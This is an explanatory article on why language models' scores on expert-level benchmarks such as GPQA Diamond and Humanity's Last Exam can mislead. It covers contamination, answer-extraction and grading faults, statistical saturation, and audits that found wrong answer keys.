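# Why language models' scores on expert-level tests can mislead: saturation, leaked answers and grading faults

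## What an expert-level score is made of

Researchers usually measure what a language model knows with a benchmark, a fixed collection of questions that different models answer under similar conditions. An expert-level question set is a benchmark whose questions are meant to require graduate or professional knowledge, with a correct answer stored for each one. The public normally sees only a headline score for each model, which is the percentage of questions marked correct. People often compare it with the score of human experts.

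In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, scoring 96.3% on 198 science questions. The firm says that experts with PhDs reach 65% on these questions, and skilled non-experts 34% even with access to the web. Most readers would conclude that the model knows far more biology, physics and chemistry than people with doctorates.

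That conclusion may be right, but it depends on more than the model's knowledge. The 198 stored answers have to be correct, and the model must not have been exposed to them before. The testers' software has to read the model's responses correctly, and the experts need to have faced the same questions under comparable conditions. Depending on which of these conditions fails, the model can look better or worse than it is.

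### The question sets

David Rein and colleagues built GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) lists it as having 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Most reported scores come from a subset called GPQA Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Rein and colleagues reserved this subset for their best questions, which both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

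Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) comes from the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Their article in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, with 41% of the questions in mathematics. About 24% are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest require a short exact answer. About 14% require the model to read an image as well as text. The organisers admitted only questions that leading models of the time had failed to answer correctly, so early scores were low by design. They think a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but would not on its own suggest that a model can do research.

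MMLU is older and broader. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, which students had gathered by hand from free online sources. The questions range from elementary-school to professional level, so only some are expert-level. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a harder successor, *MMLU-Pro*, with 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. They removed 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly, added harder problems from other collections, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options. Most questions now have ten options, which lowers the expected score from guessing to roughly 10%.

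MMLU's Professional Medicine task draws on practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A typical item describes a patient and asks for the single best of four answers. In one, a man has low blood calcium after surgeons removed his thyroid and tied off several bleeding vessels, and the test-taker must identify the damaged vessel that explains the findings. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a test-taker at the 95th percentile of the real examination scores around 87%.

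### One question, from author to percentage

One of HLE's published sample questions is about hummingbirds, which have a small paired bone embedded in the sheet of tendon that anchors a tail muscle. The question asks how many paired tendons this bone supports.

The contributor supplied the question, the answer and a written justification. The stored answers to all 2,500 questions make up the answer key, and a model's answer is marked correct if it agrees with the key. If the contributor miscounted the hummingbird's tendons, a model that knows the anatomy loses the mark, and a model with the same misconception gains it. Ambiguous wording can also cause a sound answer to be marked wrong, since one anatomist might count tendons singly and another in pairs. Multiple-choice questions also need wrong options, and careless ones can reveal the right answer to a model that does not know the science.

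HLE's organisers published the 2,500 questions and kept a separate set private. Public questions, their answers or close variants can end up in the text used to train later models, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also tune a model to a test's style and content without using its actual questions, which is called benchmark-targeted tuning or "benchmaxxing". Both can raise a model's score more than they improve the underlying skill.

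**The prompt.** The evaluator then adds instructions to the question. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) prints the instructions for HLE, which require the model to give an explanation, an answer, and its confidence as a percentage. For GPQA, Artificial Analysis lists the four options and asks for a letter on the last line. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running GPQA Diamond, each of which words its instructions differently, even though the format is simple. Their default temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, also varies, from 0 to 1. A model can lose marks it could have earned if the instructions are unclear.

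The evaluator also decides whether the model may use tools. A model with a search engine might find the hummingbird answer on a page that reproduces the test. This search-time leakage raises the score, and it can happen even if the question never appeared in the training data.

A model's response to the same prompt can vary by chance from one run to the next, and technical failures can also affect it. When Epoch AI ran open models through various commercial providers, some providers returned errors, and others sent back empty or cut-off text. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times before marking it as failed. Such a failure counts the same as a wrong answer, so it lowers the score even though it isn't evidence of what the model knows.

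Image questions cause a related problem. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of HLE, has 1,000 questions, 272 of them with images. Artificial Analysis gives models without image input only the text of those 272, and still grades them on all 1,000. Such a model may lose marks in anatomy or chemistry because it cannot see the picture. That is fair if the score is meant to show what the model can do, but the lost marks are weak evidence about what it knows.

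**The extracted answer.** A response may be several pages long, but only one letter or number from it is marked. For multiple-choice tests, a short program usually finds the answer by looking for a pattern. Artificial Analysis first searches for the word "Answer" followed by a colon and a letter. If that fails, it tries eight looser patterns in turn, and it keeps the last match in case the model corrected itself. The loosest patterns accept almost any capital letter before a punctuation mark, so a response that ignored the requested format and ended with "a shortage of vitamin D." could be recorded as choosing option D.

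Wang and colleagues chose a different fallback for MMLU-Pro. If two searches fail to find an answer in the model's response, their program picks one at random. With ten options, an answer in an unexpected format is then marked correct about one time in ten, whether it was right or wrong. This lowers a strong model's score overall. The original MMLU avoided the problem because Hendrycks and colleagues took whichever of the four answer letters the model rated most probable as its next word.

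The grader decides whether a response is correct. It can be a string match, a program, a person or another language model. A string match is enough for GPQA, because grading only requires comparing the extracted letter with the stored one. The hummingbird question needs a more flexible grader, because "4", "four" and "two on each side" could all express the same answer. HLE therefore uses a language model as the grader, known as an LLM judge. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini, and Artificial Analysis gives the same instructions to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

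Those instructions limit the judge to comparing the response with the key. It may not solve the problem or argue for another answer, which keeps the marking consistent but means that a correct response is marked wrong when the key is wrong. The judge can also make mistakes, either by accepting answers that differ from the key in substance or by rejecting correct answers because of their form.

**The average.** The last calculation is short. If a model makes *k* attempts in all, counting every repeat of every question, and *p*ᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for any other, then

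score = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) / *k*.

This score is pass@1, the share of questions a model solves on a single attempt, averaged over repeated runs. One question in GPQA Diamond is worth about half a percentage point. A single run can end at 95.96% (190 correct) or 96.46% (191 correct), but not at 96.3%, so GPT-6 Astra's figure must be an average over several runs, with about seven misses in each. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in individual responses but doesn't correct errors in the answer key, which can make a model lose the same mark in all 16 runs.

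Other scoring methods give the same model a higher score. Under pass@k, a question counts as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A developer could also let the model answer many times and submit the most common answer, although Epoch AI found no evidence that leading developers had inflated their GPQA scores this way.

A score also depends on which questions are counted. HLE's organisers publish results on all 2,500 questions. Artificial Analysis long used only the 2,158 that need no image, and has since moved to the 1,000 in HLE-Diamond. Three percentages can therefore appear under nearly the same name without being comparable.

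**The comparison with experts.** An expert baseline is the score of a stated group of human experts on the same questions as the model, under stated conditions. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.5% for untrained people recruited online and estimate 89.8% for experts, so a model at 60% is far above the first group and far below the estimate for the second. They based the 89.8% on 95th-percentile results from real examinations, and on educated guesses where no such results existed, rather than on the scores of people who sat the whole test.

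The 65% expert score for GPQA should also be compared cautiously with models' scores on Diamond, because it covers a wider pool of questions than Diamond's 198. If the Diamond questions are ones that the expert checkers got right, those checkers must have scored well above 65% on them. Using 65% as the baseline would then exaggerate a model's lead over the experts, though it wouldn't affect the model's own score.

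### Which way the faults push

| Fault | Where it enters | Usual effect on the headline score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or ambiguous key | Writing | Lowers it for strong models; raises it for a model that repeats the author's mistake |
| Clues in the options | Writing | Raises it |
| Selection of questions that earlier models failed | Writing | Lowers it, above all for the models used in the selection |
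| Contamination | Training | Raises it |
| Benchmark-targeted tuning | Training | Raises it |
| Search-time leakage | Response | Raises it |
| Errors and cut-off responses | Response | Lowers it |
| Failed answer extraction | Extraction | Mostly lowers it |
| Faulty grader | Verdict | Raises it if lenient, lowers it if strict |
| Credit for the best of several attempts | Average | Raises it |
| Saturation | Average | Leaves it unchanged but uninformative |
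| Weak expert baseline | Comparison | Leaves it unchanged but distorts the gap to experts |

A test is saturated when the best models score near the highest level observed on it and their scores are too close to distinguish statistically. Those scores may all be accurate, but a buyer can't use them to tell which model is better at chemistry.

Faults that push a score in opposite directions can also offset each other. Suppose that a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on five of them. A model knows the true answers to 90 questions, including those five, and has memorised the key's answers to five of the ten it does not know. It loses five marks because of the faulty key and gains five from memorised answers, so it scores 90%, which happens to match its real knowledge. A critic who discovered only the memorised answers and deducted them would lower the score to 85%, which is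 less accurate than the original.

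## Scores near the ceiling and the loss of separation between models

Saturation is the easiest of these faults to spot in published rankings. On Artificial Analysis's page for GPQA Diamond, GPT-6 Astra holds first and second place, with 96.3% at one reasoning setting and 96.1% at another, a difference of less than half a question. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is third with 95.3%.

Other tables put the leading models in a different order. *GPQA Diamond*, a ranking by Vals AI, another independent testing firm, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 September 2026, by 95.20% to 94.44%. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, published the same month, has Gemini ahead by 95.3% to 94.6%. One or two questions are enough to reverse the order, so the tables can disagree without either containing a mistake.

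### Top scores and retired tests

Testers have begun to drop GPQA Diamond for this reason. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an essay from May, calls it "clearly saturated". By September, Vals AI had archived the test and stopped running it on new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) also cited saturation when it removed the test from its Intelligence Index, a combined score for each model, on 4 September.

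Top scores on MMLU-Pro stopped rising earlier. On Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview leads with 89.8%, followed by the same model at a lower setting and Claude Opus 4.5, both with 89.5%. These models date from late 2025, which suggests that the firm has stopped testing newer ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original HLE as legacy evaluations.

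The top scores on HLE are still well below 100%. With tools allowed, OpenAI's September table lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, Claude Fable 5 at 63.8%, Claude Opus 5 at 63.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. The highest score a model could reach depends partly on how many of the test's stored answers are wrong.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems, has much less room for scores to rise. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that Epoch AI started on 29 September 2026.

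### How much of a score is chance

A test contains only a sample of the possible questions. A model would score slightly differently on another 198 questions of the same kind, and the standard error is the typical size of that chance variation.

Suppose that a model has a probability *p* of answering such a question correctly. Each question then contributes 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*. The average contribution is *p*, and its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is

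*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

Averaging *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a score of 94% on 198 questions, this is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 198) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

Chance affects both scores in a comparison between two models. If each model answered a separate sample of questions, the two variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 1.7, or about 2.4 points. Statisticians usually call two scores distinguishable at 95% confidence if they differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, which here is 4.7 points, or about nine questions.

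On Vals AI's ranking, this rule can't separate the leader, at 95.45%, from any of the next 23 models, the lowest of which scores 90.91%. Their prices differ far more than their scores. Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 93.43%, costs more than forty times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna, which scores 91.67%. The difference in their GPQA scores doesn't justify the higher price, though there may be other good reasons to pay it.

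The same calculation for other tests shows how much their size matters.

| Test | Questions | Score used | Standard error | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 41 | 87.8% | 5.1 points | 14.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 94.0% | 1.7 points | 4.7 points |
| HLE | 2,500 | 65.0% | 1.0 points | 2.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 89.8% | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |

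The number of FrontierMath problems, 41, is inferred from OpenAI's percentages, because 97.6% is 40 out of 41 and 73.2% is 30 out of 41. MMLU-Pro is about sixty times as large as GPQA Diamond, yet its top three results are too close to separate. On HLE the three Claude models are also too close to separate, but GPT-6 Astra is clearly behind them.

Running a test repeatedly reduces the uncertainty in a model's score less than one might expect. A hypothetical model that always answers 180 of the 198 questions correctly, always misses six, and gets the other 12 right half of the time would average 93.9%. The standard error of a single run is 1.70 points, and averaging 16 runs lowers it only to 1.47. The extra runs remove most of the luck in the 12 uncertain questions, but not the error that comes from testing on only 198 questions.

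The formula also doesn't work for a score of 100%, where it gives a standard error of zero and so implies that the model can never fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score on FrontierMath is compatible with a true success rate of around 93%, because a model that fails 7% of such problems would still solve 41 in a row about one time in twenty.

### Comparing models question by question

The 4.7-point rule is stricter than it needs to be if both models answered the same questions. A hard or easy question moves both scores in the same direction, so subtracting one score from the other cancels part of the chance variation. Only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the difference.

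Let *b* be the number of questions that only model A answered correctly, and *c* the number that only model B answered correctly. The difference between their scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

SE of the difference = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

Suppose that A misses eight GPQA Diamond questions and B misses 14, so they score 96.0% and 92.9%. Under the rule for separate samples, this three-point gap is not statistically significant, because it would have to be about 4.5 points. But if B missed the same eight questions as A and six more, then *b* is 6 and *c* is 0. The standard error falls to 1.2 points, and a gap of 2.4 points is enough. An exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that all six would favour the same model is 2 × (½)⁶, or about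 3%.

The same two scores can also fail to separate the models. If A and B share only four misses, *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, and the gap would have to be about 3.7 points to separate them. Readers therefore can't make this comparison from a ranking that gives only percentages. They need the tester to publish the result for each question.

Even this method can detect little further improvement on GPQA Diamond. It could distinguish a flawless model from GPT-6 Astra, which misses about seven questions, but not from a model that missed five, because five disagreements in the same direction happen by chance about 6% of the time. The test therefore can't show any improvement beyond about 97.5%, even if every answer in its key is correct.

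### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, set out to measure saturation across many tests at once. Their index runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more saturated tests. It takes five steps to calculate:

1. Take the five highest scores on the test, from *s*₁ down to *s*₅.
2. Replace the number of questions, *n*, with an effective sample size of *n*^α. The default is α = 0.5, which is the square root.
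3. Calculate the standard error of the gap between first and fifth place: SE = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*^α).
4. Divide the gap by this standard error: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.
5. Calculate the index: *S* = exp(−*R*²).

If the top five scores are identical, *R* is 0 and *S* is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, *S* falls towards 0. Akhtar and Reuel's team label saturation as very high when *S* is 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

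On Vals AI's ranking, first place on GPQA Diamond has 95.45% and fifth place has 93.94%, a gap of 1.51 points. The result depends heavily on α:

| α | Effective number of questions | SE of the gap | *R* | *S* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 8.4 points | 0.18 | 0.97 | Very high |
| 1 | 198 | 2.3 points | 0.67 | 0.64 | Moderate |

With α = 1, step 3 gives the ordinary standard error for separate samples. The label drops by two categories, but the five models remain indistinguishable on GPQA Diamond because *R* is still far below 1.96.

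Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. With the full number of questions, the largest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. But with α = 0.5, the standard error loses its usual meaning. In their data, the top five scores on HLE span 11.4 points. With 2,500 questions, that is almost nine ordinary standard errors, but with α = 0.5 it is only 1.23, which is below the 1.96 they require for a statistical difference.

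Using α = 1 throughout wouldn't solve the problem, because the labels would understate saturation. If five equally good models were each tested on their own sample of questions, the highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 2.3 standard errors of a single score by luck alone. That gives an *R* of about 1.6 and an index of about 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the models are equally good.

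When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, the order of the tests from most to least saturated stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). But only 18% of the tests kept the same label. The index is therefore more useful for comparing tests than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

### Saturation and stagnation

Models' scores can also cluster well below the highest score a test allows, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. It may come from a weakness all current models share, from noise in the measurements or from faults in the test. Better models or a repaired test can end it.

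LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 in the study's data, although its leading models score only about 79%. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough could end. OpenAI's September table lists GPT-6 Astra at 98.5% on that version.

The index doesn't distinguish between the two states, because it compares the gap between first and fifth place with the standard error of that gap, without using the highest score the test allows. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for that ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition.

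In their data, which come from 2025 models, the top five scores on GPQA Diamond ran from 82.9% to 87.7%. With 198 questions and α = 0.5, those scores give a saturation index of 0.88, which is labelled high. (Their table lists 564 questions for the test, which would give 0.80 and the same label.) The best score has since risen by more than eight points, so the test could still measure improvement in 2025 despite that label.

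### Sixty tests compared

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text-only benchmarks. They selected benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They then added widely cited benchmarks and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, including its age, its size, how its authors wrote the questions, and whether the questions were public.

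Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 tests, and very high in 14 of those. The count of 29 depends on setting α to 0.5. Setting α to 1 lowers the index of any test whose top scores differ at all, so fewer tests would rate high or very high. For example, the index for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, falls from 0.92 to 0.14.

Age and size predicted saturation most consistently in a statistical model that considered all the properties together. Older tests were more saturated and larger tests less so. The trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant, with 43% of the tests released in the previous two years saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

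The finding about size needs more caution because the index includes the number of questions. If two tests have the same top five scores, the larger one gets a lower value, so some of the association comes from the formula. The advice to write more questions is still sound, since a larger test can detect smaller differences. Under the rule for separate samples, distinguishing a model at 95% from one at 94% takes about 4,000 questions.

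Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no measurable difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. That is encouraging for sets like GPQA, but the effect of how questions were written is hard to isolate because tests written in different ways also differed in age.

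The study's most noticed result was that keeping test sets private seemed to offer no protection against saturation, but only four of the 60 tests were private. If exactly two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private tests could still be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Four cases are too few to rule out a large benefit from privacy or to support the study's advice not to rely on secrecy alone.

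Keeping test questions private also makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers, so its score is more likely to reflect real ability, even if several models get the same score. When Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond from its index, it also doubled the weight of private test material to 40%, which it said was to prevent gaming.

### Has the task been mastered?

If a saturated test's questions are sound and represent a skill well, close scores at the top may mean that the leading models have that skill. Akhtar and colleagues accept this, and regard saturation as a problem only when it hides differences that still exist between models.

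In a podcast published by Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking there, argues that a model with a high GPQA Diamond score can be expected to solve other self-contained science problems at graduate level, unless its developer trained it on the test. He considers a test useful even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. He also points out that GPQA lasted about two years before it was really saturated, in the winter of 2025, and credits the effort that experts put into checking each other's questions.

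Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski is less comfortable with such scores. In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected AI that scored 50% on GPQA to affect the economy and society much more than it did. Adamczewski suspects that the complexity of long, real-world tasks is inherently hard to capture in a test. Burnham replies that people expected too much from benchmarks, and that the huge investment in AI shows the progress benchmarks measured was real.

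The two largely agree about what GPQA measures. They disagree about how far its results generalise, and a higher GPQA score would not settle that. Their argument also leaves open whether models with the same score are equally good at science, though OpenAI's September table suggests that they are not.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | HLE with tools | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
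| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 97.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | not given | 83.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 87.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 73.2% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 87.8% | 21.4% |

Terminal-Bench Science consists of 70 research tasks that a model carries out on a computer. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 have the same score on GPQA Diamond but are almost 23 points apart on these tasks, a gap that chance would not easily explain even with so few tasks. OpenAI chose the tests for its own product launch and reported each model's best result at any reasoning setting, so the exact figures may overstate some models' abilities, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. These models can answer nearly all of GPQA's questions, yet they differ considerably in scientific work that GPQA does not test.

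Tests have usually consisted of text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within a few hours. In a May essay, Epoch AI similarly argued that new tests in general must give up at least one of these features or pose problems that experts cannot solve. One option is to use images. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part was first used, the best models scored about 40%. Another option is to use unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check. Such tests take more time and money to build than a set of exam questions.

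Stricter scoring can also reveal weaknesses that a high average hides. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in groups of four related prompts. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. The same five scored 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts.

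Part of that wider range comes from arithmetic. If a model succeeds 96% of the time and its failures are independent, it will succeed four times in a row only 85% of the time, while a model at 98% will do so 92% of the time. The stricter rule magnifies chance differences along with real ones, so it doesn't necessarily make the ranking more certain. It does give users a better idea of how often a model will fail at something easy, because a pass@1 score of 97% makes such failures look rarer than they are.

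## Wrong answer keys and the highest score a test allows

A test-taker who knows every answer still loses marks wherever the answer key is wrong. The share of wrong keys therefore limits the score a test-taker can reach through skill, and this limit is called the test's score ceiling. It matters most near the top of the scale. When the best models score about 96%, a few faulty questions could account for most of the marks they lose.

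### Calculating the ceiling

The expected score *S* depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the fraction of questions with a wrong stored answer, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *m* the probability that the model's answer matches a wrong key. The model earns the mark on a share *a* of the sound questions. On the faulty ones, it earns the mark only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Together,

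*S* = *a*(1 − *e*) + *e* × *m*.

A model with perfect knowledge has *a* = 1, and if it never gives a wrong answer, *m* = 0. Its score is then 1 − *e*, so a test with 5% wrong keys has a ceiling of 95%. The ceiling is slightly higher if some multiple-choice questions leave out the true answer, because even a perfect model must then choose a wrong option, which may match the key. With four options, a random guess matches the key a quarter of the time, so if every faulty question were of this kind, the ceiling would be 96.25%.

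The formula also shows how much a model loses. The difference between its accuracy on sound questions and its score is

*a* − *S* = *e*(*a* − *m*).

If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model with *a* = 90% and *m* = 10% loses four points. A model that guesses at random among four options has *a* = *m* = 25% and loses none. Wrong keys usually lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores, so the gap between them looks smaller than it is.

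Solving for *m* gives a way to check whether a claimed error rate fits a published score:

*m* = (*S* − *a*(1 − *e*)) / *e*.

The table shows how often a model must match wrong answer keys to score 96%, which is close to the top of Vals AI's GPQA Diamond ranking.

| Share of wrong keys | Faulty questions out of 198 | *m* if the model gets every sound question right | *m* if it gets 98% of them right |
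|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 8 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 5% | about 10 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 10% | about 20 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

For a given total score, *m* is lowest when the model answers every sound question correctly. A model that gets even a few of them wrong has to match more of the wrong keys to reach the same total.

### Why a model might match a wrong key

Guessing can produce a value of 0.2 when the true answer is missing from the options, but a value of 0.6 needs another explanation. The model may have memorised the key from its training data, or it may share a misconception with the person who wrote the question.

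One pharmacy question in HLE asks how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment, and the stored answer is one hour. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, interpreted the relevant US standard to mean that the one-hour limit covers only vials and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suspects that an online slide presentation, which can give the impression that one hour is correct, misled the question's author. AI research tools often give the one-hour answer too, and it is scored as correct.

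Third, the estimate of *e* may be too high because the auditors counted disputed questions as wrong when the key was right. We can't tell from a score alone which explanation is correct. Rewording the questions or reordering their options would help, since either change makes a memorised answer less useful but doesn't correct a misconception.

### How selecting for difficulty concentrates errors

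HLE's organisers tried each proposed question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and added two more models for text-only questions. All the models had to get a short-answer question wrong, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 met this standard and went to human reviewers. The reviewers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, and the organisers published 2,500.

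A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its answer key is wrong, and a filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep both kinds. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the models solve 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter keeps the other 190. If the models never match a wrong key, it also keeps all 50 faulty questions, which rise from 5% of the submissions to about 21% of the 240 questions kept.

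In general, if the models solve a share *q* of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys among the survivors is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *q*)).

The problem gets worse as models improve:

| Sound questions that the models solve | Wrong keys among the survivors, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

An organiser who repeated HLE's procedure with today's models would need much more careful checking to end up with a usable test.

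The effect may be strong in HLE. About 19% of attempts passed the filter, so if 3% of attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, about 16% of the passing attempts would have wrong keys. This estimate is rough because contributors could revise a question and try again, and reviewers later removed some errors.

The rewards for contributors also encouraged faulty questions. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. A contributor with a mistaken answer could pass the difficulty check without writing a hard question. FutureHouse blamed these incentives for the errors it found.

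Human review was the main safeguard, but Phan and colleagues told reviewers that they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Reviewers may notice vague wording in that time, but they will rarely find a mistake in a graduate-level proof. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and checked each report themselves, consulting the question's author where appropriate.

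GPQA Diamond, by contrast, only includes questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, which tends to remove wrong keys. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and that an expert agrees with a correct key 75% of the time and with a wrong one 25% of the time. If the two experts work independently, 506 of the 900 sound questions survive, but only about six of the 100 faulty ones. The error rate falls from 10% to about 1%. Real experts have had similar training and can share misconceptions, so the true improvement is probably smaller. GPQA Diamond should still contain fewer wrong keys than a test that selects questions because they were answered incorrectly.

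### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's organisers audited their questions before releasing them. They recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample in full, then discussed every reported error with the student and the question's author until they agreed. After the first round, they identified common kinds of imprecise question, removed or revised similar ones, and tested a new sample. They finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions. The article in *Nature* gives the size of each sample as 200, while Phan and colleagues give 300. With either size, sampling error alone is four or five percentage points in each direction.

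In July 2025 FutureHouse published a much higher figure for chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how the company checked the 321 text-only questions in these subjects using independent experts and its literature-search agent, Crow. FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the stored answers, with a margin of 3.7 points, and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

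The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit and the largest, separately checked the problem, answer and written justification for all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each part, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions without changes. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that seemed fixable, models suggested more, and the internal experts settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

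| Audit | Questions examined | What counted against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, general audit | Samples of 200 or 300 | Error that remained after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| FutureHouse | 321 in chemistry and biology | Direct conflict with peer-reviewed research | 29% |
| Organisers, second audit | A biology, chemistry and health subset | Disagreement after review by several experts | about 18% |
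| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | A fault in the problem, answer or justification, or too little evidence that the question is sound | 27% accepted, 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

Much of the disagreement between FutureHouse and the organisers comes from how they decide that a question is faulty. When the organisers counted every question that even one expert objected to, their figure rose from 18% to 25%, close to FutureHouse's estimate.

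They defend the stricter rule by arguing that one reviewer may not know an important fact. In several cases, only one reviewer found the decisive evidence, such as a paper from decades ago. They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm them. This is a fair objection to treating every unsupported answer as an error, but if outside experts can't verify an answer, nobody can be confident that a model deserves to lose the mark for giving a different one.

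Whether a reviewer rejects a question can depend on the standard they apply. One HLE question is about which of several foods people have recorded adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, eating. The stored answer is nectar. FutureHouse could find no good source for this. The question's author says that several papers report it, and rules out most of the other options because they name New Zealand species and no one has ever found a snakefly there. A reviewer who wants direct evidence in the literature would reject the question. But the organisers say that the answer to some HLE questions is meant to be the most plausible of the listed options, and a reviewer who accepts that standard might keep it.

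Other questions are harder to defend. The answer key for one lists oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, measured as a percentage of all matter. Scientists have made only five atoms of it, expect it to be a solid, and do not include it in published figures for noble gases on Earth.

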